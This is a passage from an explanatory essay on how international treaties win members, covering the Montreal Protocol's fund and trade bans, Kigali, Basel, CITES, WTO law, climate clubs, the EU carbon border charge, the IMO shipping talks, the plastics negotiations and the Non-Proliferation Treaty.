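With both extra time and money, a developing country could expand its production during the delay and later have the Fund pay to convert the plants. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The committee eventually began refusing such requests and ruled out funding for plants built after August 1995. The delay also fed a black market, because smugglers could buy CFCs where production was still legal and sell them in the United States, where a tax had made legal supplies very expensive. In 2000, DeSombre considered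 it an open question whether the large developing countries would ever phase out these substances. They have since largely done so, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### China, India and South Korea

China and India mattered more for their future use of ozone-depleting chemicals than for their current use. In 1986 China consumed about 46,600 tonnes of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, and India only 2,390, compared with 364,000 in the United States. But they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, and one forecast at the time put their share of world CFC consumption at a third by 2008. Growth on that scale would have offset much of the industrial countries' cuts.

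China and India said they would join only if there was enough money. China joined in 1991, the year after the parties agreed to create the Fund, and India joined in 1992. Joining restricted them little at first. Article 5 allowed their consumption to grow, and by 1994 China's had almost doubled and India's had almost tripled.

South Korea also joined in 1992, but for different reasons. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient and ignored the export ban. Early estimates of the cost of adapting were also far higher than anything it could expect from the Fund. But it could not easily replace its customers. South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the trade rules threatened its access to American and European markets.

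Yet electronics were the standard example of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 the parties decided that banning such goods was impractical. South Korea therefore seems to have joined partly because of a threat that the parties dropped a year later. Its other reasons included public concern about the ozone layer and the risk of being left with outdated technology, since large multinational companies had made clear that they would stop using CFCs.

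The OECD counted 163 parties in September 1997, and DeSombre counted 170 two years later. Every state had joined by 2009, according to *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a guide by World Trade Organization staff. The first four amendments reached universal membership in 2014, so the bans on trade with outsiders no longer applied to any state.

### Which inducements mattered

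Victor thinks that the threat of trade restrictions helps explain why so many countries joined, and the South Korean case supports him. But the import ban and the ten-year delay were evidently not enough by themselves, since both were in the 1987 text and most developing countries still stayed out until the parties had agreed to create the Fund.

The London meeting that created the Fund also adopted the general ban on exports to countries outside the treaty. Before the meeting, a country with no CFC factories could hope to keep buying from Europe or the United States, but afterwards it faced losing those supplies in 1993. Because the two changes came together, we cannot tell from the rise in membership after 1990 which of them caused it.

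DeSombre offers a way to separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the funding. A state that wanted CFCs but could not make them had a clear reason to join, because the parties would otherwise cut off its supply. China and India could make their own. If they had stayed out, they could also have supplied other outsiders, and the resulting trading bloc might have made the bans largely ineffective. It took money to bring them in, and their accession then left the remaining outsiders with hardly anyone to trade with. The OECD describes the same sequence, which fits the dates well. South Korea is a partial exception because it was a growing producer but joined mainly to protect its exports.

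The Fund also avoided a problem with payments in the ten-state example, where the states that paid would have done better to leave. Countries that paid into the Fund would have faced the trade bans if they had left, and they cared a good deal about the ozone layer. Dutch and American researchers estimated that, without any limits, the United States would have had about 6,500 more cases of skin cancer per million people in 2100 than under the treaty as it stood in 1992. The rate in the 1990s was about 2,000 per million.

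Some writers argue that rich countries would have acted anyway because each of them gained more than it spent. There is some evidence for this. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, long before the treaty, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. But spray cans were among the easier uses to give up, and it is less clear that any country would have abandoned CFCs completely while others kept them. A panel of experts concluded in 1989 that the benefits of cutting CFCs and halons were "undoubtedly much greater than the costs", but that conclusion is little guide to what one country would gain by acting alone. The argument is also weak for India, which used so few CFCs that giving them up would have made little immediate difference to its own protection.

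DeSombre shows that cheap substitutes for CFCs were not already available when the treaty was negotiated, contrary to another common explanation for its success. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, during negotiations for the Protocol. Many of the substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, and companies would probably not have developed them unless customers had to switch. From 1990 an American tax narrowed the gap, and by the middle of the decade it had tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals.

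Some companies saved money once they had to change. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, which cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year. Substitutes probably made it easier for states to join the treaty in the later 1990s, but they were still uncertain and expensive when governments agreed to it in 1987, so they cannot explain that agreement.

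Industry had its own reasons to support a treaty. American companies expected strict laws at home whatever happened abroad, and they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same costs. Those developing substitutes also wanted a world market for them. DuPont and the main American industry group therefore called for international controls while the Protocol was still under negotiation. Their support helps explain why the United States favoured a strong treaty. It also made the trade bans more credible, because powerful companies stood to profit from them.

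### Why the success is hard to copy

DeSombre calls the ozone treaty "remarkably particular". It covered a limited set of chemicals, nearly all of them man-made and used mostly in industry, whereas many everyday activities cause climate change. The companies that made CFCs often also invented and sold the replacements. The countries most worried about the ozone layer were also doing most of the damage, so they could achieve a lot by regulating their own industries.

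She also worries about the example the Fund set. Later environmental treaties promise similar aid, and the Convention on Biological Diversity makes developing countries' obligations depend on receiving it. Governments may now delay measures they would otherwise have taken, hoping that someone else will pay. Paying for every developing country to deal with climate change would also cost vastly more than replacing CFCs did.

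These points are persuasive, but they concern the cost of solving a problem more than the use of trade bans to win members. The bans also required customs officers to recognise the goods they were supposed to stop. Officers could, at least in principle, identify a cylinder of CFCs or a refrigerator, but not a circuit board cleaned with CFCs.

### The same device for HFCs

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties adopted an amendment to reduce HFCs in Kigali in October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) sets out the timetable. Industrial countries began in 2019 and must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries began in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent. A second group of developing countries starts in 2028 and must reach 85 per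 cent by 2047.

The amendment also bans trade with outsiders, but only from 1 January 2033, when parties must stop importing HFCs from them and exporting HFCs to them. A state that has joined the Protocol but not the amendment will then count as an outsider for HFCs. The notice issued by the United Nations (2017) made the ban conditional on at least seventy ratifications, and there are already far more. The ban is narrower than the one on CFCs because Article 4 does not provide for a list of products containing HFCs. An outsider could therefore keep exporting air conditioners filled with HFCs after 2033, unless the importing countries had their own laws against it.

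Membership has grown quickly even without a trade ban in force. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications of the amendment. A year later, in November 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the total at 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties, or 89 per cent after ten years. The original Protocol had reached about 87 per cent of states in its first ten years, with its import ban in force for most of that time.

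The comparison suggests that an active trade ban may matter less than its supporters think, but it is not a fair test. States considering the Kigali Amendment already belonged to the Protocol, and the developing countries among them already had access to the Fund. These states also know the ban is coming, and some may have ratified because of it.

Five of the 22 outsiders are in Africa: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. Another five are in the Middle East (Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Yemen and the State of Palestine), and five are in the Caribbean or on the nearby coast of South America (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Jamaica, Guyana and Suriname). The rest are Monaco and Ukraine in Europe, and Afghanistan, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Myanmar and Timor-Leste in Asia. Several are at war or have very small governments, so they may not have got round to ratifying.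 Iran, Iraq and Qatar might have more reason to wait, because their very hot summers create a need for a lot of air conditioning.

The head of the Ozone Secretariat had urged every party to ratify by October 2026, and that date has passed. Money may be tighter for the next few years. In November 2026 the parties agreed a Fund budget of $695 million for 2027–29, of which $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years. Their expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. The Ozone Secretariat calls the $695 million adequate.

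## Trade measures against outsiders in other treaties

Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaties on chemical weapons, hazardous waste and endangered species restrict trade with outsiders. But outsiders can get around some of these restrictions more easily than they could get around those on CFCs, which gives them less reason to join.

### Chemicals, waste and wildlife

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Under the convention's Verification Annex, parties had to stop all trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with outsiders by 29 April 2000, three years after the convention took effect. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in very large amounts, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is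 now used to make plastics. A party may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to an outsider if the outsider's government certifies that they will serve only peaceful purposes and stay in the country. The certificate must also state the quantities, the uses and the names of the users.

An outsider therefore loses its suppliers and customers among the parties for Schedule 2 chemicals. Unlike the ozone treaty, the convention makes no exception for an outsider that obeys the rules without joining. An outsider can still make the chemical itself, buy it from another outsider, or import it in consumer goods packaged for retail sale, which the parties exempted in 2000. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it needs only the certificate. Nearly every state has joined the convention, but the ban probably explains only a little of the membership, because it covers a small part of the chemical trade and many governments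 had security reasons to join.

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous waste. Article 4(5) forbids parties to export waste to outsiders or import waste from them. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that parties could otherwise have escaped their obligations by shipping waste to states outside the treaty. But Article 11 lets a party make a separate agreement with an outsider if its terms are "not less environmentally sound" than the convention's. Each party judges its own agreement and merely notifies the secretariat, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty decided on such exemptions as a group.

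The United States has relied on such agreements for decades. It signed the Basel Convention in 1990 and the Senate approved it in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out, so the United States is still not a party. It trades waste bound for recycling with other rich countries under an OECD agreement. It also has bilateral agreements with Canada and Mexico, and others that allow waste imports from Costa Rica, Malaysia and the Philippines.

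American companies lost more in January 2021, when the parties brought most dirty and mixed plastic waste under the convention's controls. A party could no longer lawfully accept this waste from the United States without a suitable agreement. But the ban binds only the parties, and American law did not stop exporters from shipping the waste, so customs officers in the receiving countries had to catch it.

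About 190 states have joined Basel, but the United States, the largest outsider, has stayed out for more than thirty years despite the ban. Article 11 spared it most of the loss, so the case does not prove that a trade ban cannot persuade a large state to join. It does suggest that parties are reluctant to cut off a large trading partner when they can legally keep trading with it. Canada and Mexico would have borne much of the harm from a strict ban.

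The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which took effect in 1975, restricts trade with outsiders even less. Its parties issue permits for trade in listed animals and plants, with stricter rules for species in greater danger. Under Article X, a party may trade with an outsider that supplies "comparable documentation" from its own authorities. Wildlife dealers soon began sending animals and plants through outsiders to get them legitimate-looking papers. In response, the parties agreed in 1994 to accept an outsider's papers only if it had told the CITES secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. De Anzizu sees the lack of a similar check as a weakness of the Basel Convention.

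Staying out therefore saves little work for a state that wants to trade in listed species. It must still do much of the paperwork that a party does, but has no vote on which species to list. More than 180 states have joined, but over such a long period that it is hard to separate the effect of Article X from the general growth of environmental treaties.

### What trade law allows

Most outsiders belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member that gives one country's goods an advantage must give it to the same goods from every other member (Article I). Article XI prohibits most import and export bans. On its face, a ban on trade with outsiders breaks both rules. A party to the treaty could not easily complain about the ban, but an outsider could, because it has not given up its trade rights by treaty.

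The exceptions in Article XX include measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also imposes limits at home. These measures must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. A separate exception, Article XXI, covers essential security interests and would probably protect the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals.

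The best guide to Article XX is the dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource but ruled against the way the ban was applied, because American officials had insisted on essentially their own programme and had negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the four complainants. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were comparably effective, and offered to negotiate. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

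The ruling favours measures that let an outsider trade if it meets the same standard as a party, as the ozone treaty, Basel and CITES do. A measure that punishes a complying state merely for not joining would be harder to defend. De Anzizu, who wrote for the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, goes further and argues that WTO rules allow environmental treaties to include trade measures against outsiders, as long as they mirror the rules between parties. She may be right, but no WTO panel has ruled on a trade ban that an environmental treaty required. In 2001 WTO members agreed to negotiate how their rules fit with environmental treaties, but only for relations between states that had joined the treaty in question, which left the position of outsiders unsettled.

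### Membership as a condition of trade deals

Governments can also use a trade agreement to reward a state for joining another treaty. The ozone treaty could block an outsider's trade only in the controlled chemicals and some products, but a trade agreement with an ozone clause might deny it market access for many unrelated goods.

Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a World Bank paper, tested whether ozone clauses in trade agreements made countries ratify four amendments to the Montreal Protocol sooner. In a World Bank database of trade agreements, they found 44 that required members to control ozone-depleting substances, comply with the Protocol, or both. The first two, the North American Free Trade Agreement and a common market in eastern and southern Africa, took effect in 1994. Twenty-five of the 44 included the United States, the European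 Union or Canada. The clauses did not require membership as such, but a country that had not ratified an amendment faced limits on trade in the chemicals that amendment covered.

The researchers estimated a hazard rate, which here means the chance that a country ratifies in a given year if it has not yet done so. Their main equation was

hazard = baseline × exp(β₁ × trade agreements + β₂ × ozone clauses + controls)

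The baseline changes over time, and the controls include a country's region and income. β₁ measures the effect of one more trade agreement of any kind, and β₂ the additional effect of one more ozone clause. A second model controls for all lasting differences between countries, such as geography.

| Amendment | Increase in yearly chance of ratifying: trade agreement | Further increase: ozone clause |
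|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

If a country had a 10 per cent chance of ratifying the London amendment in a given year, an ozone clause would have raised it to about 12 or 13 per cent. The ranges come from the two models, and several are too wide to give much idea of the size of the effect. The results for ozone clauses were clearer in the second model than in the first. A government that opens its economy may also become keener on treaties in general, and neither model fully rules this out. Every country eventually ratified all four amendments, so the study shows at most that trade deals sped up ratification. Faster ratification still had some value, because developing countries took almost eight years on average to ratify the London amendment.

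The clauses also seem to have affected behaviour. Countries used more CFCs after signing a trade agreement without a clause, though still less than the Protocol allowed. Agreements with a clause cancelled or reversed this increase. Being able to enforce the clause through the trade agreement's disputes procedure made no clear difference. Lundberg and colleagues suggest this was because most countries were already within their limits.

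The European Union's GSP+ scheme removes tariffs on most goods from vulnerable developing countries, on the explicit condition that they ratify and carry out 27 conventions, including Basel, CITES and the Montreal Protocol. El Salvador ratified two labour conventions in 2006, after changing its constitution, to keep these benefits. Such a condition works best on countries that sell a lot to Europe and cannot easily sell those goods elsewhere.

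### A tariff club for the climate

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a much broader penalty. Members of his club would each keep a carbon price, such as a tax on emissions, at or above an agreed minimum, and would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. He rejected a tariff based on the carbon in each product because it would be complicated to calculate and too small to persuade many countries to join.

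Nordhaus modelled a world of 15 regions with minimum carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the club collapsed, as the participation game predicts. A tariff of about 2 per cent brought in every region at the two lower carbon prices, but at $50 it took about 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not produce high participation. A country with a higher carbon price makes more emissions cuts and pays more for the last of them, so its costs rise faster than the carbon price, and the loss from a tariff does not keep pace with those costs.

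A general tariff on outsiders would break WTO rules, as Nordhaus recognised. He wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. An amendment would need the support of many of the countries that expected to pay the tariff.

Retaliation matters most when the club is small. If each member's tariff cost an outsider 3.6 in the participation game with ten identical states, the last outsider would face nine tariffs and lose 32.4, slightly more than the 31.5 it gains by staying out. The same tariff would also attract a new member at every smaller size, so the club would grow to ten however small it started.

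Now suppose each outsider puts an equal tariff on every member. A state deciding whether to become the sixth member faces five tariffs outside, which cost it 18, and would face four inside, which would cost it 14.4. Joining saves it only 3.6 in tariffs, but it loses the 7.5 it gained by free riding, so it stays out. A club of six or fewer now dissolves, and a club of eight or more still grows to ten. A climate club would therefore have to begin with several of the largest economies, which are the hardest to recruit.

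Poorer countries object that a single minimum carbon price would apply equally to India and Germany, although India is much poorer and has emitted far less per person. Tariffs on a country that stayed out would also hurt its farmers and clothing workers because of a decision about power stations. The club could respond by setting a lower minimum price for poor members or sharing the tariff revenue with them, much as the ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time and money. Either change would reduce the club's benefit to the climate or to its richer members. The G7 group of rich democracies founded a "Climate Club" in 2022, but without a common carbon price or a tariff.

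### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has introduced the kind of charge that Nordhaus thought too weak. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023. For goods imported since January 2026, they must also buy certificates for the carbon dioxide released in making the goods, at a price tied to the carbon price that European factories pay, less any carbon price already paid abroad.

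If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the carbon price is €80 in Europe and €20 in the exporting country, the EU's full carbon border charge is 2 × €60 = €120 per tonne of steel. Importers will pay less at first, because the EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 while it withdraws free permits from its own factories.

The charge depends on a product's emissions, not on whether its country has joined a treaty. An exporter can reduce it by using cleaner methods, and its government can collect the money itself by setting its own carbon price. This makes the charge easier to defend under the shrimp ruling than a tariff on all goods. But the charge puts only limited pressure on other governments, since it does not apply to what their producers sell at home or in other markets. An exporter might send its cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

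Still, the charge gives some governments a reason to act. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own emissions market. China and India have attacked the charge as unilateral protectionism. The United States has pressed for concessions, and in an August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU promised to work on applying the charge more flexibly.

### American threats over shipping emissions

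Powerful states can also use trade threats to keep others from adopting a treaty rule. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had drafted a "Net-Zero Framework" for the sector, which causes about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Ships would have had to meet limits on the emissions from their fuel or buy "remedial units", and the money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries. IMO members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to S&P Global.

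The United States could not have protected its shipping just by staying outside the framework. The framework was an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, whose parties must give outsiders' ships "no more favourable treatment" than their own. An American ship calling at a European or Asian port could therefore have had to follow the rules anyway. This requirement covers outsiders' ships without banning any trade, and it gave the United States a strong reason to stop the amendment before adoption.

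E&E News' *Rubio threatens to retaliate against countries that support shipping carbon tax* reported that in August 2025 four members of the US cabinet said the government would "not hesitate to retaliate" if the measure passed. On 10 October, days before the final vote, the government made more specific threats of sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa limits for crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025).

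The supporters needed two-thirds of the votes to adopt the framework, but the opponents needed only a simple majority to delay it, and they won a one-year adjournment by 57 votes to 49. The American threats were surely not the only cause, since Saudi Arabia and other oil producers also opposed the framework. But 63 states had approved it six months earlier, so the threats very likely changed some votes.

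The framework seemed to survive at first. After another round of talks in spring 2026, gCaptain described it as the only agreed basis for negotiations, despite a coordinated attempt to weaken or reopen it. But at the meeting that ended on 4 December 2026, the IMO did not hold the postponed vote, and its members agreed to negotiate a new legal text in April (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

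The new outline is weaker than the old framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the old framework set two levels of emissions targets for ships, while the new one starts with one level and splits it at a date still to be agreed. The new outline has no figures yet. Companies that miss their target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes. Tuvalu's foreign minister talked of taking the fight elsewhere, for example to the International Court of Justice.

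The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote would have made it harder to agree on the detailed rules that must follow. He also blamed changes of government and unexpected conflicts for the difficulty of the talks. His defence is reasonable, but the delay has already given the opponents much of what they wanted, and the United States never had to impose the tariffs or port fees. Members of a treaty that relies on trade bans must be ready to apply them for as long as any important state stays out.

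### The argument over plastics

Governments have been negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution for four years and still disagree about whether it should limit production. About 100 countries want it to address the growth of production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit.

Several governments wanted from the beginning to stop production from moving to states outside the plastics treaty. De Anzizu lists the Cook Islands, Ecuador, Georgia, Monaco, Norway and the EU among those that proposed rules on trade with outsiders in 2023. She suggested that negotiators consider a complete ban on importing from outsiders the plastics, raw materials and waste that the treaty covers. In *Binding the flows*, Ivanova and Zarrouk also argue for putting trade rules in the treaty, partly because small states depend heavily on imported plastic.

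The first full draft, which UNEP, the UN's environment programme, published later that year, was milder. A party could export listed chemicals and products only for permitted uses, and only if the importing state consented in writing and gave an assurance that it would handle them safely. The trade section applied these conditions to all importing states and had no separate ban for outsiders. An outsider could have kept importing by giving an assurance, much like a buyer of Schedule 3 chemicals.

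Later drafts moved further from a ban. IPEN (2024), a network of campaign groups, complained that the chair's paper did not stop parties from selling exempted products to outsiders. The *Chair's Revised Text Proposal* of August 2025 (Vayas Valdivieso, 2025) had no rule on trade with outsiders. It included the GATT's wording against arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade restrictions, but in brackets, to show that governments had not agreed on it. The talks in Geneva ended without a treaty.

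A new chair, Julio Cordano, issued another paper in August 2026. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in Renewable Matter's *Plastics treaty Cordano presents Aid to Negotiations but disappoints science* that the paper removed the trade provisions but kept language protecting trade from environmental measures. Cordano calls it an attempt at balance, and delegates can still change it. They will discuss it informally in December before formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*.

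It is not surprising that these provisions have disappeared, since the states most likely to stay outside a strict treaty are helping to write it and have little reason to accept a penalty aimed at themselves. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Back to Basics* (2026) suggests that, if the talks stay blocked, willing countries could write a strong treaty on their own and let others join later, as happened with the ban on anti-personnel mines. Those countries could agree on a trade ban more easily, and would need it more, because large plastics producers would probably start outside. If the EU were among them, their market would be big enough for the ban to hurt outsiders. But customs officers cannot tell by looking which chemicals a plastic toy contains, so the parties would have to rely on tests or on papers from the exporting country, which dealers have abused in the wildlife trade.

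## Why states join arms treaties or stay out of them

Every party to the Montreal Protocol gains a little from every other party's restraint, but weapons mostly threaten their owner's rivals. Pakistan gains very little from Peru's decision to do without nuclear weapons, but would gain a great deal if India made the same decision. A government considering an arms treaty therefore cares more about which states have joined than how many, and it wants to be able to check that they comply.

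### One rival at a time

In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said Sweden did not want to, but that this would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) treats the spread of nuclear weapons as a large number of such local rivalries.

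He models each one as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both hold back, but each is tempted not to. If neither rival builds the bomb, each gets 0. If both build it, their bombs cancel each other out and each gets −c, where c is the cost of building. If only one builds it, that state gets z − c and its unarmed rival gets −z, where z measures the intensity of the rivalry. With z = 5 and c = 2, a state gains 3 by arming, whatever its rival does. Both therefore arm, and each ends up with −2.

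The nuclear powers can change this by offering a reward for joining a treaty (a) and threatening a penalty for staying out (d). Together these must be worth at least z − c, which is 3 here. The powers must also deter cheating. Suppose a party that cheats escapes detection with probability q, and if caught loses the reward and suffers a penalty s. It will comply only if (1 − q)(a + s) is at least z − c. With an even chance of detection, the reward and the penalty for cheating must add up to at least 6.

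A single offer to every state has to satisfy the most reluctant one, so it gives all the others more than they need to join. If three states need rewards of 1, 3 and 10, a uniform offer must give each of them 10, for a total of 30, while separate offers total 14. But separate offers take a lot of negotiating. Verdier concludes that the most efficient approach is a treaty for the states that need little persuasion, private deals for those that need more, and penalties for those that would need too large a reward. He reports that membership data for the Non-Proliferation Treaty fit this pattern.

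The model fits Sweden less well than Verdier suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, Sweden would have wanted the bomb even if West Germany went without. Erlander described an easier problem, closer to polio eradication, because Sweden was willing to hold back if it could be confident that West Germany would too. Strict inspections can make a treaty more attractive to such a state, whereas in the participation game a more demanding treaty attracts fewer members. Australia waited until 1973 to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Switzerland until 1977, partly, it seems, because they doubted that other states would comply.

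### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers latecomers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. Under Article IX, a "nuclear-weapon State" is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear state and must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, even if it already has some.

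Without a fixed date, a state could have tested a bomb first and then joined with the privileges of a nuclear power. But the date means India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by disarming. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of parties, including all five nuclear powers.

A non-nuclear state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Article III requires a state that joins late to open talks on inspections no later than the day it deposits its instrument of accession. The resulting agreement should take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. North Korea joined in 1985 and took more than six years to bring its agreement into force.

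In return, the treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises help with it. Article V also offered non-nuclear parties the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as for digging canals, with no charge for research and development, but no state has ever taken up the offer. Access to reactor fuel mattered more. At first, a state outside the treaty could buy nuclear supplies by accepting inspections only at the plant that used them. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which controlled almost all the fuel for sale until 1977, began to demand inspections of a buyer's whole nuclear programme. Outsiders then had to accept much the same inspections as parties, so staying out no longer brought much commercial advantage.

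The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no promise to defend a state that gives up nuclear weapons. In June 1968 the UN Security Council offered an assurance that its members would act if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear party with nuclear weapons. The assurance was weak because the nuclear powers on the Council could veto any action. In 1995 all five nuclear powers also promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, though all but China made exceptions.

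Many governments disliked the NPT's terms. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, non-nuclear states called the treaty discriminatory and its security guarantees insufficient, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". The record printed by the IAEA shows that four states voted against the text in the UN General Assembly in 1968 and 21 abstained, including Argentina, Brazil, France and India. South Africa voted in favour but stayed out of the treaty for 23 years.

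American and Soviet allies had better assurances than the treaty offered, because a superpower had promised to defend them. These alliances also let the superpowers put pressure on their allies. South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, but gave it up after the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction in South Korea and promised to keep its troops there.

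### The latecomers of the 1990s

Several important outsiders joined between 1991 and 1998. *A Subtle Call to Greatness*, a study of American policy in those years, argues that the end of the Cold War made this possible because the United States could push much harder on outsiders that had been able to evade pressure while the superpowers competed. The individual cases suggest this was only part of the explanation.

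President F. W. de Klerk dismantled the six nuclear weapons South Africa had built, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state on 10 July 1991. He first publicly revealed that the weapons had existed in March 1993. By then Cuban troops had left nearby Angola, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the government wanted to end its isolation. It may also not have wanted to leave the bombs to a future African National Congress government.

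China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August. Both had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so the treaty let them keep their arsenals. France had said since 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party, so joining changed little for it. China had more to give up, because parties must require inspections when they export nuclear material, and it had been helping Pakistan's nuclear programme. But it also wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

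Argentina and Brazil had each run secret nuclear programmes and were suspicious of each other. After civilian governments replaced military ones, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. Argentina joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 February 1995 and Brazil on 18 September 1998, after several years of inspecting each other. They also wanted easier access to foreign technology.

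New leaders were part of the reason South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined arms treaties. Vaynman, a political scientist, argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval can make arms control possible because rivals become less certain about each other's intentions, and some take the risk of an agreement with thorough inspections.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept control of their launch. It acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 5 December 1994 in return for American money, Russian reactor fuel and written promises called the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it, but none promised to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine might not have been able to keep a working arsenal anyway.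 Even so, governments will now find it harder to persuade another state to disarm in return for written assurances.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly because of China, which had fought a war with it in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. The treaty would have let China keep its weapons while India had none. Pakistan said it would join if India did. Both tested weapons in 1998. India has since won access to nuclear imports without joining. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though other governments have long assumed so. It sees them as a last defence against neighbours that outnumber it. For all three countries, joining as non-nuclear states would mean disarming while a rival kept its weapons or its larger army.

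North Korea joined in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made this a condition for supplying nuclear reactors. The Soviet Union never built them, and its promises of protection lost their value as it collapsed. In March 1993, after inspectors found signs that North Korea had hidden plutonium, it gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before the three months ran out. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and needed to wait only one more day. The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice, and the other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. It is the only state to have withdrawn, as a Washington research institute notes in CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

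The treaty has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether North Korea still counts as one. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have never joined.

### Chemical weapons in the Middle East

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to destroy its chemical weapons and accept inspections, with no privileged class of members. By 2025 it had 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not parties.

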